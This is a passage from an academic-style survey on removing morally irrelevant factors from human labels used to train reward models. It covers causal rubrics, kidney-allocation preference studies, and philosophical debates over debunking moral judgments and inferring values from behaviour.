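Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use tie pairs without listing any irrelevant features. They ask a language model which features make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these features, which gives pairs with a clear winner. To make a tie, they pair two answers with an unrelated question, so neither is useful. A longer answer that also explains more would normally win, but here the explanation doesn't help, so the reward model learns not to reward the length.

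With one type of reward model, the method averaged 87.8 percent accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, up from 82.5 percent for an earlier method that also uses added pairs. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, the gain was two points, and accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by about three points. If this method were applied to moral labels, the language model would have to choose which features count as morally relevant, and the reward model would be trained according to that choice.

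Instead of adding pairs to the training data, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the influence of pairs that seem to depend on presentation. They take the answer that people preferred and neutralise its formatting, length or tone. Then they compare the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one before the edit ($m$) and after it ($m'$). With a single edited version, the sensitivity of the pair and its weight in training are

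$$s = |m - m'| + \mu\,F, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s),$$

where $F$ is 1 if the edit makes the rejected answer win and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ sets the extra penalty for such a flip. If the lead falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the pair counts half as much as before. If it falls to −0.1, the edit has reversed the preference, and the pair keeps only a tenth of its influence.

Liu and colleagues recalculate these weights throughout training. Calculating them only once, before training, produced a reward model that did worse than one trained in the ordinary way. Their method raised accuracy on the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, where the worse answer tends to have the more impressive style, from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for a smaller model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for a larger one. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the smaller model no longer favoured the more stylish answer but had not learned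 to identify the better one.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's internal summary of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and compute the score from the causal part alone. A second predictor predicts people's preferences from the non-causal part, while training changes that part to make the predictions fail.

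They tested the method on a crude form of flattery. In the training data, they put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones, so that it predicted people's choices without making the answers better. In the test, they added it equally often to good and bad answers. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and theirs by only 1.7.

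That is a good result, but it's not clear that the method would remove a bias that the annotators share. Training removes anything that predicts people's preferences from the non-causal part. If annotators excuse first-person narrators, viewpoint predicts their labels, so we would expect it to end up in the causal part. Limiting how much information the causal part can hold may keep out some such cues, but because they are weak or redundant, not because they are morally irrelevant.

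### Training the language model itself

Demir and colleagues found that their ordinary reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the question described someone as white or male than when it described them as black or female. They therefore tried to make the language model itself ignore these differences when they are irrelevant. They built about 2,500 pairs of questions that differ only in race or gender, and marked for each pair whether the difference should affect the answer. For pairs where it shouldn't, they trained the model to give equally good answers to both questions.

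Comparing the scores of the two answers directly doesn't work. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between answers to the same question, so adding 5 to every score for one question would leave its predictions unchanged. Demir and colleagues get round this by scoring both answers under the same question. Let $x$ be the question about a woman and $x'$ the one about a man, let $y$ and $y'$ be the model's answers to them, and let $\tau$ swap words such as "she" and "he". The penalty is

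$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

The first term measures whether the answers written for the man would be as good for the woman with the pronouns changed, and the second measures the reverse.

The researchers started with a model that they had fine-tuned only on conversations that mention no people. It treated the groups alike but wasn't very helpful to any of them. Ordinary training against the reward model made it more helpful and more biased. Training with the penalty made it almost as helpful, and other language models rated its answers as the most even-handed. But every method they tried only slowed the growth of bias.

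One of the simpler methods trained the model to give similar word-by-word probabilities under the two questions. The trained model did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests, but it inserted short remarks about race or gender into longer answers. A model can therefore pass a test limited to verdicts and still treat people differently when it gives advice.

### How much of this work concerns moral labels

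Most of these methods remove the effects of length, format or flattery. Srivastava, Liu and Yang and their colleagues didn't train on verdicts about who acted wrongly. Their closest training data were comparisons of how safe or harmless answers are, which mix moral judgments with much else. Demir and colleagues deal with a morally important bias, but mostly in ordinary requests for help.

Hwang and colleagues apply a related method to moral decisions directly. They look for directions in the model's internal activity that respond to the time frame or the vividness of a description, and remove them. In the simplest case, with one direction $u$ of length 1, this means replacing the activity $h$ with

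$$h - (h \cdot u)\,u,$$

which no longer has any component along $u$. They also tie the model's decisions to a stable set of values, to counter stories slanted towards other values. They report that the combination consistently reduced reversals. But in moral dilemmas, time frame and vividness had mostly changed verdicts no more than a paraphrase did, so there the anchoring to values has most of the work to do. A model anchored to bad values could be just as steady.

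None of these studies takes human moral labels that a known irrelevant factor has distorted, trains a model to ignore that factor, and checks whether the model's verdicts improve. When the factor is length or format, researchers can check the result on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but they have no known answers for checking verdicts on a family quarrel.

### When training removes the wrong thing

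A rewrite meant to change only one feature often changes others. Srivastava and colleagues warn that paraphrasing an answer may accidentally alter its substance, and Liu and colleagues admit that their edits sometimes remove useful information. In the two-feature model, suppose every rewrite that warmed the tone also cut the mention of harm. Each tie pair would then contain a cold answer that mentions the harm and a warm one that doesn't. Training on these pairs as ties would push $w_x$ and $w_z$ towards each other, when the aim was to bring $w_z$ to zero. The model would learn that a warm tone makes up for ignoring the harm.

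People can catch many such errors by reading the pairs. When two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten dilemmas, they agreed that every one kept the central conflict, and 94 percent passed all of their checks. But a faithful rewrite may still remove evidence. In one dilemma, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea and asked whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. His opinion of himself doesn't change what he did, but it may be a sign of how he treated her. Training a model to ignore such remarks would remove a bias against confident narrators, but it would also make the model ignore any evidence the remarks contain.

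Counterfactual invariance can require a model to ignore a feature's morally relevant effects as well as the feature itself, because it keeps fixed only what the feature does *not* cause. Suppose a story says that a man distrusts the police because officers have repeatedly stopped him for being black. If he had been white, they would presumably not have stopped him, so the counterfactual story changes his race and leaves out the stops. A model that is invariant to race in this sense must give the same verdict on both stories, so it must ignore the mistreatment too. A narrower requirement, such as invariance when only the word "black" changes and the stops remain, would let the model ignore skin colour but still take account of the mistreatment. People face the same choice when they decide whether affirmative action responds to skin colour or to history.

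Demir and colleagues try to limit such mistakes by marking some pairs as ones where race or gender should affect the answer. They concede that these marks are contestable normative claims, so they don't plan to publish their division of the data as if it were the truth. Shaw and colleagues also say moral irrelevance is subjective, though they read every distractor and removed events that might excuse someone from a duty, such as a death in the family.

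The most serious failure happens when the rewrites are perfect but the feature is morally relevant. In the two-feature model, let $z$ be 1 if an answer mentions that the harm was intentional, rather than if its tone is warm. Suppose people's choices are the same as before, and a researcher who thinks only outcomes count labels 900 pairs as ties. The numbers in the table stay the same, so the weight on intention falls from 0.62 to 0.06. She could remove the influence of the number of victims in the same way, by labeling saving one person and saving five as a tie.

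Sauter and Schirmer show that the technique depends little on which feature someone wants to remove. They recorded how the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B changed when, for example, family members replaced strangers in a dilemma. Subtracting the average change made the model less sensitive to family, and adding it made the model more sensitive. They did the same with suffering and with good consequences, which lowered scores on general tests of ability by one to three points. They suggest that a legal system might need less of this sensitivity and a personal assistant more, but somebody has to make that moral judgment before adjusting the model.

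Lower agreement with human labels doesn't show whether a model was trained to ignore the wrong feature. Removing a bias that the annotators share has to lower agreement, just as much as removing something they were right to care about. In the example, people favoured the answer with $z=1$ in 65 percent of the comparisons that varied nothing else, and after training with 900 ties the model predicts 51.5 percent. The gap is the same whether $z$ stands for a warm tone or for intention.

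## A worked case: judgments about who should get a kidney

A researcher can ask people which features a model should ignore rather than decide alone. A group based mainly at Duke University has done this since 2016 for the panel member's problem of who should get a scarce kidney. The group has also proposed a way to correct people's judgments before anyone relies on them.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

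In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets may tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a type B donor, while two others each have blood type B and a type A donor. The first patient can swap with only one of the other two, and details of the software usually determine which. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to break such ties using people's moral judgments.

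Researchers asked 100 online participants to name four features of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. They kept the three most popular: age (80 responses for, 10 against), health-related behaviour such as drinking (53 for, 5 against) and general health (44 for, 9 against). Age probably did well partly because the instructions gave it as an example. Criminal record received only 9 responses for and 4 against, but this may mean only that few people thought of it.

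Another 289 people then compared pairs of imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This gave eight profiles and 28 pairs, and everyone judged every pair. Participants chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94 percent of the comparisons that included him. They chose the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank 56 percent of the time, and the 30-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission 43.5 percent of the time.

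The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use. They also made a moral judgment of their own, that the number of transplants should come first. The algorithm therefore used the scores only to choose between sets of swaps that tied for the most transplants, and would never save one high-scoring patient instead of two low-scoring ones.

In simulations, the results depended on the order of the eight profiles and hardly at all on their exact scores. Scoring had the most effect on patients who are hard to match, such as a type O patient with a type AB donor. She can accept only type O kidneys, and only type AB patients can use her donor's. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that such an algorithm always favours the higher-scoring profile. If 55 percent of people would choose one patient and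 45 percent the other, the less popular patient loses every tie between them.

### Correcting the verdicts

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct people's judgments as well as collect them. A surgeon told them that he had been woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. The two researchers would like a computer to predict what he would decide if he were informed, clear-headed and impartial.

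The procedure starts with surveys that ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features should and should not count in deciding who gets a kidney. Researchers tidy up the answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants whether they accept the revised list. In preliminary surveys, the vast majority rejected race, gender, religion and wealth, and almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success. People disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependents.

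Participants then choose between patients, or flip a coin, when the accepted features conflict. This step is included because people seem better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should weigh. A computer fits a model to each person's choices.

The last step that Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020) propose in *AI Methods in Bioethics* is to correct for mistakes. If people say that race shouldn't count but it helps to predict their choices, researchers would change the model to ignore it. They would also check whether otherwise similar black and white patients get the kidney equally often, since a postal code can reveal race indirectly. To correct for ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information and measure how the verdicts change, much as others tested the Marshall hypothesis about the death penalty. To correct for confusion, they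 would vary how much participants have to consider at once. Someone who gives drinking great weight when each patient has nine features, but not when each has three, may have lost track. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that she may instead think drinking matters more in some contexts than others.

| Step | Diagnosis it uses | Moral input, and who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| List the features that should and should not count | Irrelevant factor | Judgments about relevance, from survey participants |
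| Edit and retest the list | None | Extra features, from ethicists; approval, from new participants |
| Collect verdicts on pairs | None | Verdicts on cases, from participants |
| Fit a model to each person | None | None directly, though researchers choose what kinds of rule it can represent |
| Remove bias | Irrelevant factor | The rejected features, from participants; how to treat stand-ins such as postal codes, from researchers |
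| Correct for ignorance | False factual belief | Which facts matter, from participants and researchers |
| Correct for confusion, order and wording | Inconsistency | Which of two conflicting verdicts to trust, mostly from researchers |

### Answers that change from day to day

The procedure is easiest to apply if each person has a settled view to correct. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do by asking them to choose between the same pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another. In the larger study, participants almost never changed their answers to three easy pairs, but on three controversial pairs they gave their usual answer only 86 to 88 percent of the time.

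These figures make people look steadier than they are. If someone gives her usual answer with probability $q$, two of her answers on different occasions disagree with probability

$$2q(1-q),$$

which is about 24 percent when $q$ is 0.86. The figure is somewhat lower if a few people do most of the wavering, but a survey that asks each question once would miss all of it.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Close calls reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another, so this inconsistency makes people harder to model. Some surveys use each answer to pick the most informative next question, which tends to be a close call.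 *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that this did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, when a person's preferences changed drastically and patients had many features.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's choices. In the larger study, models of the same person in different sessions agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73 percent. Models of a simulated person who always followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89 percent, so more than half of the disagreement between models of the same real person may come from the modelling.

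If one patient in a pair really has the stronger claim, a person who departs from her usual answer 14 percent of the time is wrong at least that often. But if she thinks the claims are equal, she still has to pick somebody, so picking different patients on different days isn't a mistake. Boerstler's participants couldn't say that the claims were equal. The coin-flip option would help to separate indifference from error.

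People's reasons also make it harder to know what to correct. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans while they chose between patients. Some chose by a single important feature, and others gave each patient points. Half used thresholds or something similar. For example, one participant cared whether a patient had dependents but not whether there were one or two, because losing a parent was terrible either way. A model that adds a fixed amount for each dependent would misrepresent this view, even if its data were accurate.

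Six of the 20 participants were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One of the four had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant were irrelevant, but later considered them "even though I said that shouldn't matter", having come to see working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life. The procedure for removing bias would have treated the earlier statement as correct and removed the influence of working hours, even though the statement may have been the mistake.

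### Noise or learning

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), examined how people's judgments change. It analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and again did so more often on difficult pairs.

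The researchers also estimated how much each feature influenced a person's choices in each session. If $w_k$ is feature $k$'s share of the total influence, they measured how widely the influence was spread by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k \ln w_k.$$

Someone who relied equally on all eight features would have an entropy of about 2.08, and someone who relied on only one would have 0. Among the 196 people with the steadier answers, entropy tended to fall from one session to the next, so they were relying on fewer features.

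The participants may have been learning what they cared about, in which case a model should follow their later choices, or saving effort, in which case their earlier choices are better evidence. Tiredness from one sitting should wear off before the next, but boredom with the study might not. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

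Another 153 people were relatively unstable both in their repeated answers and in the models fitted to each session. The researchers divided participants at the median, so about half would count as unstable on each measure even if everyone were quite steady. The importance these 153 people gave to different features shifted a lot between sessions. They may have answered partly at random, not yet formed a view, or judged each case on its own without trying to follow a rule. Models trained on their choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher than models of the steadiest group. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict random answers.

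A lasting change supported by reasons is more likely to be learning than noise, but someone could still reflect for two weeks and settle on a worse rule.

### One invented pair

Suppose researchers apply the procedure to the panel member, who spends two weeks judging pairs of patients, including Alma and Boris. All details and numbers are invented. The last two columns show how much each difference between Alma and Boris favours Alma, according to models of the member's choices in each week.

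| Feature | Alma | Boris | Week one | Week two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 12 | 20 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Years waiting | 6 | 2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Dependent children | 2 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Drinks a day before diagnosis | 0 | 4 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Race | White | Black | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | | | +1.3 | +0.5 |

Her raw verdict is that Alma should get the kidney, and both models predict it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the totals imply a 79 percent chance of her choosing Alma in week one and 62 percent in week two.

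The member says race shouldn't count, so the researchers remove it. She also believes that people who used to drink heavily lose their new kidneys sooner. The hospital's records show that they don't, and after she reads them, drinking has half as much influence on her choices. The remaining influence may come from blame, which better information about transplants wouldn't remove.

| Chance that she chooses Alma | Week one | Week two |
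|---|---|---|
| Raw | 79% | 62% |
| Without race | 73% | 55% |
| Without race or the false belief | 65% | 45% |

The corrected verdict is still Alma with the week-one weights, but Boris with the week-two weights. Either is defensible, since the member may have got bored and stopped thinking about the children, or she may have decided that favouring parents was unfair to childless patients, as some interviewees thought. Researchers could ask her, though she might invent a reason to fit her latest choices. Averaging the two weeks gives Alma a 55 percent chance, but this assumes that both weeks deserve equal trust.

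### Whether the result is still the public's view

Suppose a hospital surveys its city's residents, corrects their verdicts in this way, and adopts a policy that most of them would have voted against. The residents could object that the policy reflects the views of people who don't exist. This objection is awkward for Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg because they argue that the public pays for public hospitals and so has some right to have its values represented. They call their method "artificial improved democracy" and accept that basing policies on idealised views would be controversial.

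They answer that correcting confusion and bias, like correcting ignorance, only holds people to standards they already accept. They compare this with language. A speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar, and linguists describe what she knows rather than her mistakes.

The comparison works well when people would recognise the slip. Someone who learns that race affected her choice between two patients will probably want to take that choice back. The comparison works badly for Alma and Boris, because the member may not know which week's judgment was the slip. It also fails for anyone who sincerely thinks that a feature on the rejected list should count, because the standard then comes from other people's answers to a survey.

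The answer is also stronger for the surgeon than for the city. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the surgeon to make the final decision and to reconsider when the computer disagrees with him. He can reject the computer's correction, whereas a resident whose corrected opinion goes into an average never sees the correction. A hospital could show residents their corrected verdicts and use only the ones they accept, but some people would refuse good corrections along with bad ones.

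## Whether the diagnoses presuppose moral knowledge

The researchers who wanted to correct people's choices about kidneys needed a list of features that shouldn't count, and they got it by asking people. A sceptic could call this circular. A learner studies human judgments because it doesn't yet know what is right, but to correct them it has to know which factors are irrelevant, which facts matter, or which of two conflicting commitments to keep, all of which it set out to learn.

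The objection is stronger against some uses of the diagnoses than others. A learner needs little moral knowledge to show that somebody has made a mistake, more to identify which judgment is mistaken, and usually even more to replace it with a better one.

| Diagnosis | What it shows with almost no moral premise | What a learner needs to locate the error | What a learner needs to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
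| Irrelevant factor (order or wording) | Some verdicts are false, at a rate of at least half the share of people who would reverse | A reason to trust verdicts given in one order more than in the other | Grounds for a verdict that don't depend on the order |
| False factual belief | The verdict lacks some of the support the person thought it had, but no minimum rate of false verdicts follows | A judgment that this fact bears on the verdict, which the person often supplies | A judgment about which way the true fact counts, and how much |
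| Inconsistency | At least one of the conflicting judgments is false, so at least a third of them if there are three | A view about which judgment deserves the least confidence | The same view, and often a new principle that fits what remains |

The first row holds only for factors like order and wording. A learner needs a moral premise from the start to show that race or distance has caused a mistaken moral judgment.

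### Rini's regress

In 2016 the philosopher Regina Rini argued that anyone who debunks a moral judgment has to rely on other moral judgments, which somebody could debunk in turn. Yeo sets out her argument using an experiment by Matthew Liao and colleagues on the Loop case. In this case, a trolley diverted from five people would circle back and kill them anyway if one man on the side track weren't in its way. People's verdicts on Loop depended on whether they had read another trolley case first. A debunker who wants to discard these verdicts then runs into trouble:

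1. The debunker assumes that if order changes people's verdicts, and they haven't simply learned something from the earlier case, the process behind the verdicts doesn't track moral truth.
2. Rini thinks this assumption rests on judgments about particular acts. We consider an act such as breaking a promise, and refuse to accept that it is wrong when we read about it first but permissible when we read about it second.
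3. Those supporting judgments may resemble the Loop verdicts closely enough to share their faults.
4. To rule this out, the debunker must show that the supporting judgments come from a process that does track moral truth. That takes further moral judgments, which also need checking.

If the checking never ends, Rini concludes, the debunker never earns the right to discard the Loop verdicts.

Yeo replies that step 3 conflates two kinds of doubt. The first is that order might also affect the supporting judgments, which researchers can test. Alex Wiegmann and colleagues found that verdicts on pushing the man did not change with order, so a debunker could use those verdicts as support. The second is that the supporting judgments might be wrong in some unspecified way. No experiment gives rise to that doubt, and it applies to every belief. An optometrist has to trust her own eyes to examine a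 patient, but this is no reason to stop testing people's eyesight.

Yeo also argues that a regress would weaken a debunking argument without destroying it. Suppose new evidence raises the justification for the premise about order by 0.1 on some scale. Trust in the Loop verdicts falls by a fraction $D$ of that amount. Trust in the supporting judgments falls by a fraction $S$ of the resulting loss, and the premise then loses a fraction $B$ of what they lost. After one round, the premise has gained

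$$0.1 - 0.1 \times D \times S \times B.$$

If $D$ is 0.5, $S$ is 0.7 and $B$ is 1, the gain is 0.065. It disappears only if all three fractions equal 1.

Even this is too pessimistic, because the effects don't stop after one round. A premise that has lost some support does less damage to the Loop verdicts, so the supporting judgments recover a little and the premise recovers with them. The only gain $J$ at which everything balances satisfies

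$$J = 0.1 - DSB \cdot J, \qquad \text{so} \qquad J = \frac{0.1}{1 + DSB}.$$

With the same numbers, $J$ is about 0.074, and in the worst case it is 0.05. So in this model, a premise that undermines its own support keeps at least half of its gain. But nobody knows how to measure these fractions, and the model assumes that evidence can justify the premise at all.

### Starting with no moral beliefs

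Rini grants the debunker a moral premise and then asks what supports it. The argument that Kumar and May borrowed comes from Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, which argues that evolutionary debunkers need some moral premise to say that evolution misled people. In her example, evolution may have made people suspicious of anyone who looks different from them, but we think this led them astray only because we already believe that racial discrimination is wrong.

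Vavova separates two principles that debunkers tend to confuse:

- If you have no good reason to think a belief is true, you can't rationally keep it.
- If you have good reason to think a belief is mistaken, you can't rationally keep it.

Both principles require a good reason to be independent of the beliefs in question. The first principle would rule out far more than moral beliefs. We can test our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside everything we have learned through any of the senses, we have nothing left to test the senses with. Vavova therefore accepts only the second principle, which requires the debunker to produce evidence of error. Something counts as evidence of error only in light of other beliefs, so the debunker has to leave enough of those beliefs unchallenged.

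She infers a rule of thumb, the "Inverse Rule of Debunking", that the more ambitious a debunking argument is, the weaker we should expect it to be. She compares this with disagreement. Suppose Anne disagrees with you about abortion but shares your other moral views, while Clarisse disagrees with you about every moral question. Anne's disagreement should worry you more, because you can use the many moral views you share to see that she might be right.

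*Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* lists Vavova, Rini and Kahane among the critics who deny that good arguments of this kind are possible. It adds that philosophers would have to stop using them in normative ethics if these critics were right. But Vavova's objection is to the evolutionary part. She accepts a local argument based on a study in which people preferred CVs with stereotypically white names to otherwise identical CVs with stereotypically black names. We don't need to know how this preference evolved to see it as evidence of a mistake, because we already think that a candidate's race is irrelevant to the job.

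This answers the charge for an adult who has many moral beliefs and doubts a few of them. A new member of the kidney panel is in that position, since she began learning about fairness long before she saw a patient's file. A machine that has only the panel's past votes may not be in that position.

### Values and biases that fit the same votes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a learner that sees only what a person does. They divide the person into a reward function $R$, which scores actions by how well they serve what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, ignorance and bias. Her policy $\pi$, the full list of what she would do in every situation, is then

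$$\pi = p(R).$$

The learner can't find $R$, even though it knows $\pi$ perfectly. If $p$ is a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, then $p(R) = \pi$ for every reward function $R$, so every reward function fits her behaviour.

Suppose the panel member approves the 62-year-old man when his file comes first and rejects him when it comes second. All of these descriptions predict exactly those votes:

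| What she wants | How she gets from wants to votes |
|---|---|
| To give the kidney to whoever has the strongest claim | Sensibly, except that the order sways her |
| To give it to whoever has the weakest claim | She votes as the woman in the first row would, against her own aim |
| To approve him when he comes first and reject him when he comes second | Perfectly |
| The opposite of that | She always picks the option she likes least |
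| Nothing | She votes this way whatever she wants |

More votes wouldn't help, because the learner already knows how she would vote in every case. Hearing her say that order is irrelevant wouldn't help either, because that is just more behavior that each description could account for.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that the mistake could be serious. Whatever the learner does on her behalf, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that it can't rule out.

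The obvious reply is that most of these descriptions are absurd and a learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any description that fits her behaviour contains enough information to work out her policy, since one only has to apply $p$ to $R$. So no such description can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
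2. A few extra lines turn the policy into an absurd description, such as a perfect reasoner who wants to do exactly what she does.
3. The absurd descriptions are therefore among the shortest that fit.
4. A realistic description is probably much longer, because it has to record how strong each of her biases is and when it operates.
5. Reversing both halves of a realistic description adds very little length, so simplicity can't separate what she wants from its opposite.

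The argument has limits, most of which they acknowledge. A description's length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true description could be a single 0. They assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one that can express a few basic operations briefly, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Step 4 is a conjecture, which they support with examples such as anchoring, where an arbitrary number changes how much people will pay for something. The effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. If step 4 is wrong, the realistic description may be as short as the absurd ones, but it still isn't shorter.

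Step 5 is less decisive than it sounds, because two descriptions of similar length can have very different probabilities. The usual way of favouring simplicity halves a description's probability for every extra bit of length, so a description only 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times as likely. But the argument doesn't determine whether the true description or its reverse is shorter, so a learner that relied on simplicity could become very confident of the wrong one.

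The learner might do better if it could see how Alice reaches her decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and stays in against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that she will lose. She acts the same way in both cases but makes different calculations. Psychologists rely on similar differences when they study how people reach moral judgments. But an observer still has to interpret what happens in Alice's head to know that a quantity there stands for her chance of winning.

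So a learner needs at least one assumption that it can't infer from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions", and they conclude that people must share some of them, because people often agree about who is being irrational. Their result doesn't show that the assumptions have to be extensive or controversial.

### Premises that all sides accept

One good candidate is Yeo's premise that moral truth doesn't depend on the order in which someone reads about cases. He thinks this is part of our concept of morality, rather than a generalisation from verdicts on acts. Someone who believes that only pleasure is valuable may reconsider when she hears a good counterexample, but when a psychologist finds that a verdict changes with the order of the cases, nobody wonders whether the truth changes too.

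Rini disagrees because she thinks moral truth could conceivably depend on order. She points out that some pairs of statements about what would have happened seem true in one order and not in the other. Yeo answers that the order may change how the statements strike us without changing whether they are true. His argument seems stronger, and in any case a learner only needs the premise to be true, even if it isn't true by definition.

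Rini compares the debunker to someone testing whether a cat can recognise spiders, who would apparently have to recognise spiders herself. Yeo replies with a case in which the tester doesn't have to. One of two boxes, red and green, holds a spider and the other holds a ball of dust. Only the cat can see inside. Over many trials it pounces on each box half the time, so it is wrong half the time, whichever box the spider is in. If it chose red 70 percent of the time, it would be wrong in at least 30 percent of trials. To work this out, the tester has to assume only that the spider and the dust stay where they are.

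But she still doesn't know which box to open, just as a learner whose only premise is that order doesn't matter can't tell who should get the kidney.

We can sometimes locate errors in moral judgments using non-moral facts. Yeo describes an argument by the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill that sympathy is a poor guide to which beings are in pain, since people attribute less pain to outsiders and sometimes sympathise with robots. He suggests that arguments like this may not rely on moral judgments. That goes slightly too far, because doubting a moral verdict on these grounds requires accepting that pain matters to it. But hardly anyone rejects that premise, and with it we can identify particular verdicts to doubt, such as a harsh one about an outsider whose pain the judge underestimated.

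### Asking people what is irrelevant

If a learner needs premises about relevance, it could ask for them. In an invented survey, 1,000 people say whether various factors are irrelevant to who deserves help. The learner removes the influence of any factor that at least 80 percent call irrelevant:

| Factor | Share who call it irrelevant | Result of the 80 percent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the questions | 99% | Removed |
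| Race | 95% | Removed |
| Distance | 55% | Kept |

People can be right that race is irrelevant and still let it affect their verdicts, so using their judgments to correct their mistakes is less circular than it looks. The learner has to assume that people's general judgments about relevance are more reliable than the verdicts they conflict with, which is easy to believe for race and for the order in which cases are presented.

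The cutoff is harder to defend. A cutoff of 50 percent would remove the influence of distance, and one of 96 percent would keep the influence of race. Even keeping distance favors the 45 percent who didn't call it irrelevant over the 55 percent who did, because the model goes on responding to distance as the labels do. The learner could instead give its verdict both with and without the influence of distance and mark the question as open.

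The answers may also depend on how the survey asks the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1983 in which the order of questions affected how people assessed their own values. They conclude that a learner can't simply adopt people's own account of when they are being rational. The learner can partly fix this problem by varying the order and seeing which answers stay the same. If 99 percent of people call order irrelevant whatever order the questions come in, their support for that premise doesn't depend on order. But prejudices can also be stable, so an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

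Suppose the learner works in an invented country where most people think men have a stronger claim to a kidney than women do. They aren't ashamed of this, and only 10 percent call a patient's sex irrelevant. A model trained on their verdicts picks the man over an otherwise identical woman in 90 percent of comparisons. The 80 percent rule removes the effects of order and race, but the model still picks the man just as often. It may even look more trustworthy, because its preference for men no longer varies with the order of the files.

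A larger survey wouldn't help. If 1,000 people each had an independent 55 percent chance of being right about some factor, the majority would be right about 99.9 percent of the time. But people who absorbed a prejudice from the same schools and families don't make independent errors, so surveying more of them adds little evidence.

The other diagnoses might still reveal the bias. Suppose many respondents favour men because they think a father's death leaves children poorer than a mother's does, but records show that this is false. Correcting the belief might lower the preference for men from 90 percent to 65. Suppose also that 85 percent agree that nobody should get worse medical care because of a trait they were born with. If 90 percent think that sex should count, at least 75 percent must hold both views, which seem to contradict each other.

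They can reply, though, that the principle about inborn traits needs exceptions, since taken literally it would also forbid doctors to match kidneys by blood type, and that sex is another exception. To reject this reply, the learner has to judge that blood type is a good exception and sex a bad one. It could always side with the more general principle, but in a country with a bad general principle, that policy would overrule people's decent verdicts about particular patients. Asking people how confident they are wouldn't settle it either if they are surest of the prejudice.

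### Mutual adjustment, as in science

Some moral realists accept that people need moral beliefs to correct moral beliefs, but deny that this is a special problem for ethics. Richard Boyd argued in 1988 that science works the same way. Scientists rely on theories they already hold to build instruments and interpret what they observe, and then revise the theories in light of the observations. He thought people could use reflective equilibrium to revise their moral beliefs in the same way.

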